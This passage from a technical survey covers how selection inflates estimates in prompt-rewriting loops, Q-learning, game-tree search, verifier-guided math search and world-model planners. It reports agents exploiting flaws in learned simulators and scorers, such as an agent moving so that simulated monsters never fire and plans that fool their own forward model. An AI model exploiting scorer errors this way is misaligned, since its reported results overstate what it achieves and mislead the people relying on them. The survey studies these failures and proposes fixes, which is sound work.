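Realizability is especially hard to satisfy for an agent smaller than its environment, because the agent cannot hold a complete and accurate model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant also ask whether a prior can account for the problems with proposals that a search has optimized to score well under that same prior. They think human judgment could not. Smith and Winkler's proof implies that a correct prior could account for them however hard the search optimizes, so the doubt is about whether any planner of limited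 size could have a correct prior.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang's experiments on self-improvement loops show how these problems combine in practice. They predicted the overstatement of single choices and also ran complete loops, for which they had written down the design and five hypotheses in advance. They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

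Each run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored the rewrites on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, the same ones in every round. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, it adopted the highest-scoring rewrite if that beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection, and repeated each setup eight times. The table gives their greedy acceptance results in percentage points. The overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 questions.

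| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

When the loops used 16 questions for selection, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their real accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set led to much better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other two tasks, where few rewrites were real improvements.

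The overstatement was just as large with a newer model and better starting points. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction for TREC and used 16 questions, the average reported gain was 14.8 points, but real accuracy fell by 1.5. GEPA, a published program that evolves instructions, reported a gain of 25 points from a strong start, but the real gain was 1.6. Its overstatement was up to 1.9 times what the reliability model predicted, probably because GEPA had already used the same questions to decide which instructions to keep in its pool. Still, GEPA's real gains were about as large with 16 questions as with 256. The smaller set let it try about ten times as many instructions for the same budget, which made up for the noisier scores.

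Shrinkage worked well on single choices. In runs where Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the 600 questions, they estimated reliability using only the loop's own records up to that round. With 16 questions, the winning rewrite's lead over the average of its round was 5.0 points too large on average. After shrinkage, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the real one. Individual forecasts were much less accurate because the reliability estimate from any one run was imprecise.

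A Bayesian rule for deciding whether to adopt a rewrite took its prior from a pilot run on the same model and task, and adopted the best rewrite only if its posterior mean was above zero. In replays of single decisions with 16 fresh questions each, greedy acceptance lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. About 59% of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful, a slightly higher share than under greedy acceptance. With a prior from a different task, the rule still avoided most of greedy acceptance's losses, but it was no better than a conventional significance test.

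The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 questions, loops using the Bayesian rule finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy loops and beat them in only 10 of 32 paired runs. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the results show no sign of a benefit. On TREC, loops using a conventional significance test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy loops because the test rejected most of the large early improvements.

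Reusing the questions probably explains much of this. The current instruction was selected partly through luck on those 16 questions, and every later rewrite must beat its inflated score. This already makes greedy acceptance cautious after the first few rounds, so adding a Bayesian threshold corrects for the same luck twice. The prior also describes errors on fresh questions, which makes it the wrong error model for a reused set. Hu and Tang call the effect lock-in. Consistent with it, rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh questions predicted 9.7. In a small trial on TREC with 64 questions, drawing new ones each round doubled the number of rewrites that the loops adopted and lowered the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. Hu and Tang didn't isolate lock-in as the cause. On the math task, where the Bayesian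 rule did worst, 5.7 points below greedy acceptance, a simpler problem was that its prior came from a single pilot run.

Shrinkage was also a poor way to report a loop's total gain. The table compares methods over 151 runs with 16 selection questions, where the real gain averaged 6.2 points. The unseen questions served only to compare the starting instruction with the one in use after 19 rounds.

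| How the loop's gain is estimated | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection-set gains after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unseen questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unseen questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unseen questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error, but its typical error was no smaller than that of a test on 16 unseen questions. Because all the rewrites share an error, shrinkage took too much off the large real gains on TREC and too little off the results on the other tasks. The test on 64 unseen questions used 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score rewrites, but its typical error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average gain. Hu and Tang calculate that reliably detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

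## How overestimates build up in plans of many steps

Hu and Tang's loops selected an instruction in each of 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous winner. A planner working out a sequence of actions also selects repeatedly, because the value of the first action depends on what it will choose at the second step, and so on. The usual method starts at the last step. The planner finds the action with the highest estimated value there, treats that estimate as the value of reaching the step, and uses it to choose an action at the step before. Each choice favors estimates that are too high, so each step can add a new overestimate.

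Suppose a plan has ten steps, with five equally good actions to choose from at each, and the estimate of what each action contributes has an independent, bell-shaped error of typical size σ. At the last step, the highest of the five estimates is 1.16σ too high on average. The estimate for the step before includes that overestimate and adds another 1.16σ, so over all ten steps the plan looks, on average, 11.6σ better than it is.

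This is much faster than the slow growth that comes from comparing more plans in a single choice, but the same formula explains both. Five actions at each of ten steps make almost 10 million plans, and working backward finds the best-looking one without listing them all. With n actions at each of L steps there are n^L plans, and the total error of each has a typical size of σ√L. The upper bound σ√(2 ln N) then becomes

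σ√L · √(2L ln n) = L · σ√(2 ln n)

so the overestimate grows in proportion to the length of the plan. If every step also earns about the same amount, the overestimate stays a constant percentage of the total. For a ten-step plan picked at random, the errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of 3.2σ in either direction.

Overestimates still build up when chance events come between the choices. In Gelman's decision tree from *The optimizer's curse*, a chance event comes before each choice between two options. Gelman and his colleagues noted in 2007 that a tree made only of choices, or only of chance events, is easy to evaluate because the planner can merge its levels into a single maximum or a single average. When choices and chance events alternate, the planner has to work through the levels in order.

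Suppose Gelman's tree had three such stages, with equally good options and errors of σ at each. The chosen option at the last stage is overestimated by 0.56σ on average. Averaging over the situations doesn't remove this overestimate, and the middle and first stages each add another 0.56σ, for a total of 1.69σ. Planners that search inside learned simulators chain their predictions in a similar way. Replanning after each step shortens the chain, because observed results replace some of the estimates.

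### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions work. One of its best-known methods is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. It stands for the total future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each action the agent observes a reward r and a new state s′, and updates its estimate:

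Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves toward it.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the new state offers five actions that are each truly worth 10. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the agent estimates the five actions at 9.4, 10.8, 10.1, 9.0 and 10.7, its estimates average 10, but the update uses the highest, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72. The agent then uses this inflated value when it updates earlier states.

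If the same thing happens in every state, the overestimate builds up over repeated updates. Suppose all values are too high by b, and the top estimate in each state is too high by another 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, each new target is then too high by 0.9 × (b + 0.8). b settles at 7.2, so the agent values actions worth 10 at about 17. With a discount factor of 0.99, b would settle at about 79.

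Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of the problem. They considered agents that use a neural network or a similar approximation in place of a table, which adds errors to the estimates. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, and n actions are equally good, each target is too high on average by

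γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The overestimate is zero when the best action is so far ahead that errors can't change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz expected the overestimate to be close to its maximum in navigation, because many movements lead to about equally good places, and nearer zero in game playing, because few moves in a position are good.

They also worked out when the overestimate would ruin the agent's choices. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, an action i steps before that reward is worth γ^i. When the goal is distant, moving one step closer changes this value very little, so a small overestimate can make a state farther from the goal look better than a nearer one. With five actions and a path of 10 steps, the errors have to stay below 0.065, even with the most favorable discount factor. With 60 steps, the limit is 0.0094. These limits apply to a bad case, in which all the actions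 at a state tie.

In their experiments, a simulated robot with five actions had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best of the six approximation methods, learning worked at moderate discount factors and failed completely at 0.98. Two other methods never did better than random behavior. In one of the weaker runs, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

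With its estimates stored in a table, Q-learning reaches the correct values given unlimited experience and a suitable learning rate, but this can take very long. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets and the option of walking away with $0. A bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly brought this down to about $9.60.

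The bets had nearly identical estimated values because each one leads back to the same table, so each estimate includes the same inflated maximum. Walking away ends the game, so its estimate doesn't include that maximum. This shared overestimate doesn't affect the choice among the bets, but it makes every bet look better than leaving.

### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, which learn from different experiences. For each update, the agent picks one set at random. If it picks Q_A, it finds the action a* that has the highest Q_A value in the new state, but takes the value of that action from Q_B:

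Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

In the example with five actions, Q_A ranks the second action highest, at 10.8. Suppose Q_B, trained on different experiences, rates the five at 10.3, 9.8, 9.5, 10.6 and 9.8. The target uses Q_B's value for the second action, 9.8, and comes to 9.82 instead of 10.72. This is too low, but it could just as easily have been too high. The error that made the second action look best in Q_A doesn't affect its error in Q_B, so Q_B's error for the chosen action averages zero. Cross-fitting corrects the forecast for a winning treatment on the same principle.

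Van Hasselt proved that, on average, such a double estimate never exceeds the best action's value but can fall below it. The average shortfall equals the average value lost by choosing the wrong action. With three actions whose true values are one error standard deviation apart, the double estimate is 0.32 standard deviations too low on average, while the ordinary maximum is 0.22 too high. Double Q-learning can therefore replace an overestimate with an underestimate of similar size. In a small maze with random rewards, its estimate of the starting state's value after 10,000 steps was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, but it earned much better rewards.

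Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, looked for overestimation in DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a neural network and reached human-level scores on many Atari video games. These games have no randomness, so noisy rewards could not be the cause. The researchers compared DQN's estimates in six games with the rewards its final strategy collected. The estimates consistently ended higher than these rewards, in some games far higher, and the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

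Double DQN, a modified version of DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy that DQN already keeps. The copy is only partly independent of the current network. Still, the estimates came much closer to the real rewards, learning was steadier, and scores on several games rose substantially. The higher scores show that the overestimates had been damaging the agent's choices.

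The same paper proves that overestimation doesn't require random or independent errors. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but the average of their squares is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For the five estimates in the example, this guarantees an overestimate of at least 0.35, and the actual overestimate was 0.8. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

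### When looking further ahead gives worse moves

In a two-player game, minimax search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and passes the scores back to the current position. It takes the highest score where the program moves and the lowest where the opponent does. Taking the highest score favors overestimates and taking the lowest favors underestimates, so the errors partly offset each other. Even so, deeper search can make the choice of move worse.

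Around 1980, Beal and Nau independently discovered that looking further ahead in a game can make evaluations less accurate. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) describes Beal's model, in which every position is a win or a loss and the evaluation mistakes one for the other with a fixed probability at any depth. Suppose each position offers two moves, the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, and 38% of positions are lost for the player to move, a share that stays constant from level to level. In a lost position, both moves lead to a win for the opponent. If the evaluation mistakes at least one of those wins for a loss, the lost position looks won, which happens 19% of the time. Won positions are misjudged 7% of the time. Overall, looking one move ahead raises the error rate from 10% to 12%, and looking four moves ahead raises it to 19%.

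In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau proved a general version for games in which every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones. As the search gets deeper, the chance of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n), because the moves increasingly receive the same score and the program has to pick among them at random. This holds for almost every evaluation function whose errors are independent, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game. Nau later proved the same for a game that Judea Pearl had invented only to study the efficiency of search.

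In practice, though, chess programs play better the deeper they search, and researchers have spent decades explaining why. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) summarizes this work and tests how several features of a game interact. The three that matter most are the number of moves per position, the similarity of nearby positions, and the number of distinct values the evaluation can give.

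Chess positions usually offer many moves, which makes errors more likely in Beal's model. With five moves instead of two, a lost position in the model would look won 41% of the time. But Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko explain that nearby chess positions usually have similar values, which the model left out. If wins and losses come in clusters, a won position tends to have several winning moves, so one mistaken evaluation can't make it look lost. When Nau added strong dependence between neighboring positions to a simulation, the effect could disappear.

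Chess programs also use finely graded scores instead of just "win" and "loss." Luštrek repeated Beal's analysis with continuous scores and bell-shaped errors. Deeper search then helped even when neighboring positions were not similar. Positions many moves ahead are often clearly won or lost, and an error of ordinary size rarely makes a clearly lost position look won. With only a few possible scores, the problem returned, because each level of search discards high and low values until only two are left.

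Minimax also makes the scores vary less. When two moves are equally good, the higher of their estimates is too high by 0.56 error standard deviations on average, but its standard deviation is 0.83 times that of a single estimate. If the upward shift is about the same for every move, it doesn't affect the ranking, and the smaller variation makes the ranking more accurate. It also helps that real games can end early. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that deeper search stops making decisions worse when enough positions are final, since their values are then known exactly.

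However, Nau and colleagues found situations where looking ahead hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game both players can win should have some regions like this. They modified minimax to recognize these regions and search less deeply there.

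### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, explores promising moves more than others, while an exploration setting keeps it returning to neglected ones. It also passes averages up the tree instead of maxima. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested the most common version on artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the chance that a move other than the best one turns a win into a loss.

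At a critical rate of 1, where every wrong move loses, longer searches chose worse moves than short ones. This happened with every number of moves per position, evaluation method and exploration setting tested. At a rate of 0.9, the problem appeared mainly when there were many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

They also proved that this failure can happen with perfect evaluations, so it comes from averaging, not from the optimizer's curse. Suppose each position has two moves and every wrong move loses. The program is winning right after the correct move and losing right after the wrong one. One move later, it is winning in 100% of the positions that can follow the correct move and in 50% of those that can follow the wrong one. After a second move the figures are 50% and 25%, and after a third they are 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every move,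 so after the seventh it is less than one percentage point. A search that explores evenly spends most of its effort on these deep positions, where the averages for the two moves are nearly the same.

The proof requires an exploration setting above 300 for a search of 100 positions, although settings near 1 are common. In the experiments, the problem occurred at much lower settings than the proof requires. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but they didn't establish whether the search gets worse in chess.

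### Language models with a verifier

A language model can solve a math problem step by step while a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the model continues only the highest-scoring ones. The search therefore selects by estimated value again and again. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this approach with asking the model to solve the problem many times.

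Yu and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH). They trained an outcome verifier, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a step verifier, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct. The search kept b partial solutions at a time. At every step the model wrote eight continuations of each, and the search kept the b candidates that the verifier scored highest. Yu and colleagues then compared b finished solutions from the search with b independent attempts. This comparison favors the search, which generates about eight times as much text.

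With one solution per problem, the share of GSM8K problems solved was more than 20 points higher with search guided by the step verifier than with independent attempts. Independent attempts had overtaken this search by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and they led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent attempts overtook the search guided by the outcome verifier at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

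The table gives DeepSeekMath's results on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. Each figure is the search's lead over independent attempts, in percentage points. In the last two rows, neither the model nor the verifier had trained on problems of the level tested.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
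| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search loses most on hard problems, which are the ones it is supposed to help with. Unfamiliar problems increased the loss by a further 7 to 9 points with the outcome verifier but only 1 to 2 points with the step verifier, so the evidence that unfamiliarity makes the loss worse comes mainly from the outcome verifier.

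To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the outcome verifier's failed searches, the verifier had discarded every workable partial solution available at some step. They also gave the verifier up to 256 candidates for the first step. With more candidates, more problems had at least one workable first step, but the verifier found few of the extra ones, and in some cases its success rate fell.

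One bad selection is enough to ruin the search, and longer solutions require more selections. If the verifier has a 5% chance of discarding every workable path at each step, the search still has a workable path after ten steps 60% of the time and after thirty steps 21% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that keeping more paths reduces this buildup but doesn't eliminate it. If a search keeps eight paths, it takes eight overrated bad candidates to make it fail, instead of one.

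Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is right. Coverage favors varied samples, and the paths a search keeps often share early steps, so they tend to fail together. Coverage is the right measure when something, such as a test suite for a program, can reliably check the finished answers. Someone without such a check has to pick one answer, and a verifier's errors can lead to a bad choice among independent attempts too. The coverage results therefore don't show that independent attempts would give that person better answers.

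In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of the single answer each method returned, using models of about the same size. On MATH, a search that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution solved 38.2% of problems, compared with 35.2% for picking the independent attempt the verifier scored highest, but it generated nearly three times as much text. The verifier's scores for correct solutions to the same problem varied a lot, especially on hard problems. Training the verifier to give steadier scores and averaging several verifiers raised the accuracy of Monte Carlo tree search from 37.4% to 39.4%.

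Yu and colleagues found that picking partial solutions with some randomness, favoring those with higher scores, made a workable one up to 12 percentage points more likely to survive a selection. They didn't report how this affected finished solutions or test whether larger verifiers or more training data would solve the problem.

Results from 2026 suggest that whether a larger search helps depends largely on how reliable the verifier is for the problems at hand. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) increased the number of paths and the number of candidates per step together, from one to eight. Outside the verifier's training domain, the verifier-guided searches began to get worse when both numbers reached about five on olympiad problems and about three on science questions. The verifier made fewer mistakes within its domain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*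 (2026) lists Monte Carlo tree search as suitable only when the verifier is at least 90% accurate.

Exact checks can limit the harm from overestimates. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a search that used true verdicts on finished answers to decide where to branch again had higher coverage than independent attempts on 902 problems. Its coverage was 75.6% against 73.0% with 8 attempts, and 82.6% against 80.8% with 128. Theorem proving offers a similar check because a compiler accepts only valid proofs, so a partial proof that a learned guide overrates can waste time without producing a wrong answer. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes one problem from the Putnam mathematics competition on which a search with a learned guide found a proof after 5 expansions, compared with 45 for random search. One problem is little evidence of the average gain.

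## Experiments on planners that search inside a learned model of the world

Planners for robots often use a world model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, so they can compare thousands of sequences without moving the robot. In 2026 several research groups carried out the chosen plans in a simulator to measure how far the results fell short of the predictions.

### How the cross-entropy method plans

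Most of these planners use the cross-entropy method, or CEM. The planner starts with a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal. The world model summarizes each picture as a list of numbers, and predicts how that list will change as the robot acts. In a typical setup, the planner then does the following:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell curve.
2. Use the world model to predict the final state for each sequence.
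3. Give each sequence a predicted cost, which is the distance between its predicted final state and the goal.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
5. Fit a new bell curve to those 30, by taking their mean and spread.
6. Draw 300 new sequences from the new curve and repeat, for 30 rounds in all. The plan is the mean of the last curve.

Here, a lower predicted cost means a higher estimated value. The true cost is the distance between the goal and the state the plan actually reaches, so the plan's value is overstated by the true cost minus the predicted cost.

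This search scores 9,000 sequences in rounds. Each round samples near the best-scoring sequences from the round before, including those that scored well because of model error, so the sequences are not independent draws from a fixed set. If the model underestimates the cost of some family of sequences, the search moves toward that family and samples it more densely.

Some planners use a closely related method called MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which gives better sequences more weight when it refits the curve. Others use gradients to calculate which small change to each action would lower the predicted cost fastest, then make that change and repeat.

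According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues coined the term "reality gap" in 2010 and suggested that the controllers that do best in simulation often rely on the simulator's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulator of a game with fireball-throwing monsters, and the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) planned a production change for a simulated chemical reactor, and the plan that looked best in their learned model broke the reactor's pressure limit. They described planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model." Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) defined the effect mathematically in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement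 Learning*. They train a controller on n simulated worlds that differ in details such as mass and friction. The *simulation optimization bias* is the best score that any controller gets on those n worlds, averaged over random sets of worlds, minus the best average score that any controller could get over all possible worlds. It is never negative, and it shrinks as n grows. The chosen controller can't do better over all possible worlds than the best controller, so its score on the n worlds overstates its true performance by at least this much on average.

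### When a longer search ends in a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the planner once on each problem and carried out its current plan after every round. In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. With DINO-WM, a published world model, the plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the typical true cost rose after round 11.

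With independent, bell-shaped errors of equal size, more search never lowers the realized value on average. The fall on Wall must therefore come from errors that break those conditions, like those described under "When more search selects a worse plan." Comparing 900 sequences per round instead of 300 did little harm by itself, and the final plan solved 45% of the Wall problems.

On two other tasks, with a world model called LeWM, success fell much less. It dropped from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

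Tian and colleagues also tested how well predicted costs tracked true costs as the search on Wall went on, by carrying out 50 candidates from the same round and comparing the two. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at round 20 only 44% did. This share plays the same role as the reliability in the shrinkage formula. It probably falls because the candidates become more alike in quality as the bell curve narrows, while the errors in their predicted costs don't shrink as fast.

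### Scores that cannot recognize the bad plans

A planner could avoid this loss if it could detect when a plan no longer worked. For problems that CEM had solved in at least one round, Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores separated the later plans that still worked from those that failed. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5.

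| Score | Wall | Cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The novelty scores are meant to detect predictions that don't resemble the training data. But the search has already selected plans whose predicted final state looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one of the bad plans were as close to the training data as real pictures are.

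Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 52% on Wall. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range, it lowered the rate from 64% to 61%, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues then tried comparing a plan's actions with the states the world model predicted for it. They trained a small network on the world model's training data to estimate the action that led from one state to the next. During planning, the network estimates actions from the predicted states. If the plan calls for a total movement of 4 but the network estimates a movement of 2, the planned actions and the predicted states are inconsistent.

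The models in these experiments predict one state for every five actions, so the network can't recover the individual actions. Moving left and then right can end in the same place as standing still. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to recover single actions did no better than guessing their average, while a network that estimated the sum of the five was almost perfect (an R² of 0.96). The check therefore compares only the sums, and the planner adds a penalty to each candidate's cost:

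cost used for ranking = predicted cost + λ · (average squared mismatch)

Here λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The penalty only has to move a good plan ahead of a bad one for the same problem, not identify bad plans in general. It does this when λ times the difference in mismatch is larger than the bad plan's lead in predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The table counts the problems that each planner solved in at least one round and those among them that its last plan failed. It then gives the success rate of the last plan, with and without the check. PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, Reacher moving a jointed arm to a target, and PointMaze steering through a maze. (For MPPI, the counts use the mean plan and the success rates use a sampled plan, so the two can differ slightly.)

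| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the end | Share lost | Final success | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
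| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

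Seven of the thirteen planners lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. The check raised the success rate of all seven planners in the first group, five of them by a statistically significant margin. It brought no significant gain in the second group, where five of the six planners had a lower success rate with it. Tian and colleagues recommend the check only for planners that lose many problems. Identifying those planners requires carrying out plans to see whether they work.

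The share lost exaggerates the harm from searching longer, because it counts a problem as solved if the planner solved it in any of 30 rounds. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in some round but never more than about 83 in the same round. A planner whose plans changed at random from round to round would also lose some problems. But random changes don't explain the pattern, because in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the later plan that failed had a lower predicted cost than the earlier one that worked.

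A longer search can also weaken the check. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, still far above the 28% without it. On Cube the longer search did no harm. The Wall result fits Yudkowsky's argument that a wide search will also find the flaws in a correction.

The losses on Wall also have an unusual cause, an error in the published training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the search settled on actions that were too large. An ordinary test of prediction accuracy didn't reveal the mistake. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of problems lost fell from 52% to 5% and success rose to 82%. The two largest figures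 in the table therefore come from this one error. Losses also occur on Reacher and Cube, though those on Cube are modest.

Robots usually replan as they go, which hides much of the damage. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then plans again from wherever the agent is. Planning twice in this way, CEM solved 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, where the search runs longer, the check still raised the success rate from 70% to 81%.

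### Search failures and scoring failures

Tian and colleagues' test detects planners that find a good plan and then discard it, but a planner can also fail because it never finds a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguish these two causes. In a *search failure*, the planner never tries a good plan that the model would have scored better than the chosen one. In a *scoring failure*, the model gives a bad plan a better score than a good one.

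Telling search failures from scoring failures requires a plan that is known to work. For most tasks, Jia and colleagues replayed a short piece of a recorded demonstration in the simulator and made its final state the goal. The demonstrated actions therefore solve the task. If their predicted cost is lower than that of every candidate the planner tried, the failure is a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure. In one PushT problem, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091 and the best of 900 recorded candidates had 0.33, so this was a search failure.

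The table shows results for two simple two-dimensional tasks, PushT and Wall, and two sets of robot-arm tasks, Metaworld and a simulated kitchen called RoboCasa.

| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
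| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues explain the pattern with the bound given earlier, under which the chosen candidate's true cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. The bound holds because the planner picks a worse candidate only when the difference between the two candidates' errors outweighs the difference in their true costs, and the largest and smallest of N errors are each at most σ√(2 ln N) from zero on average.

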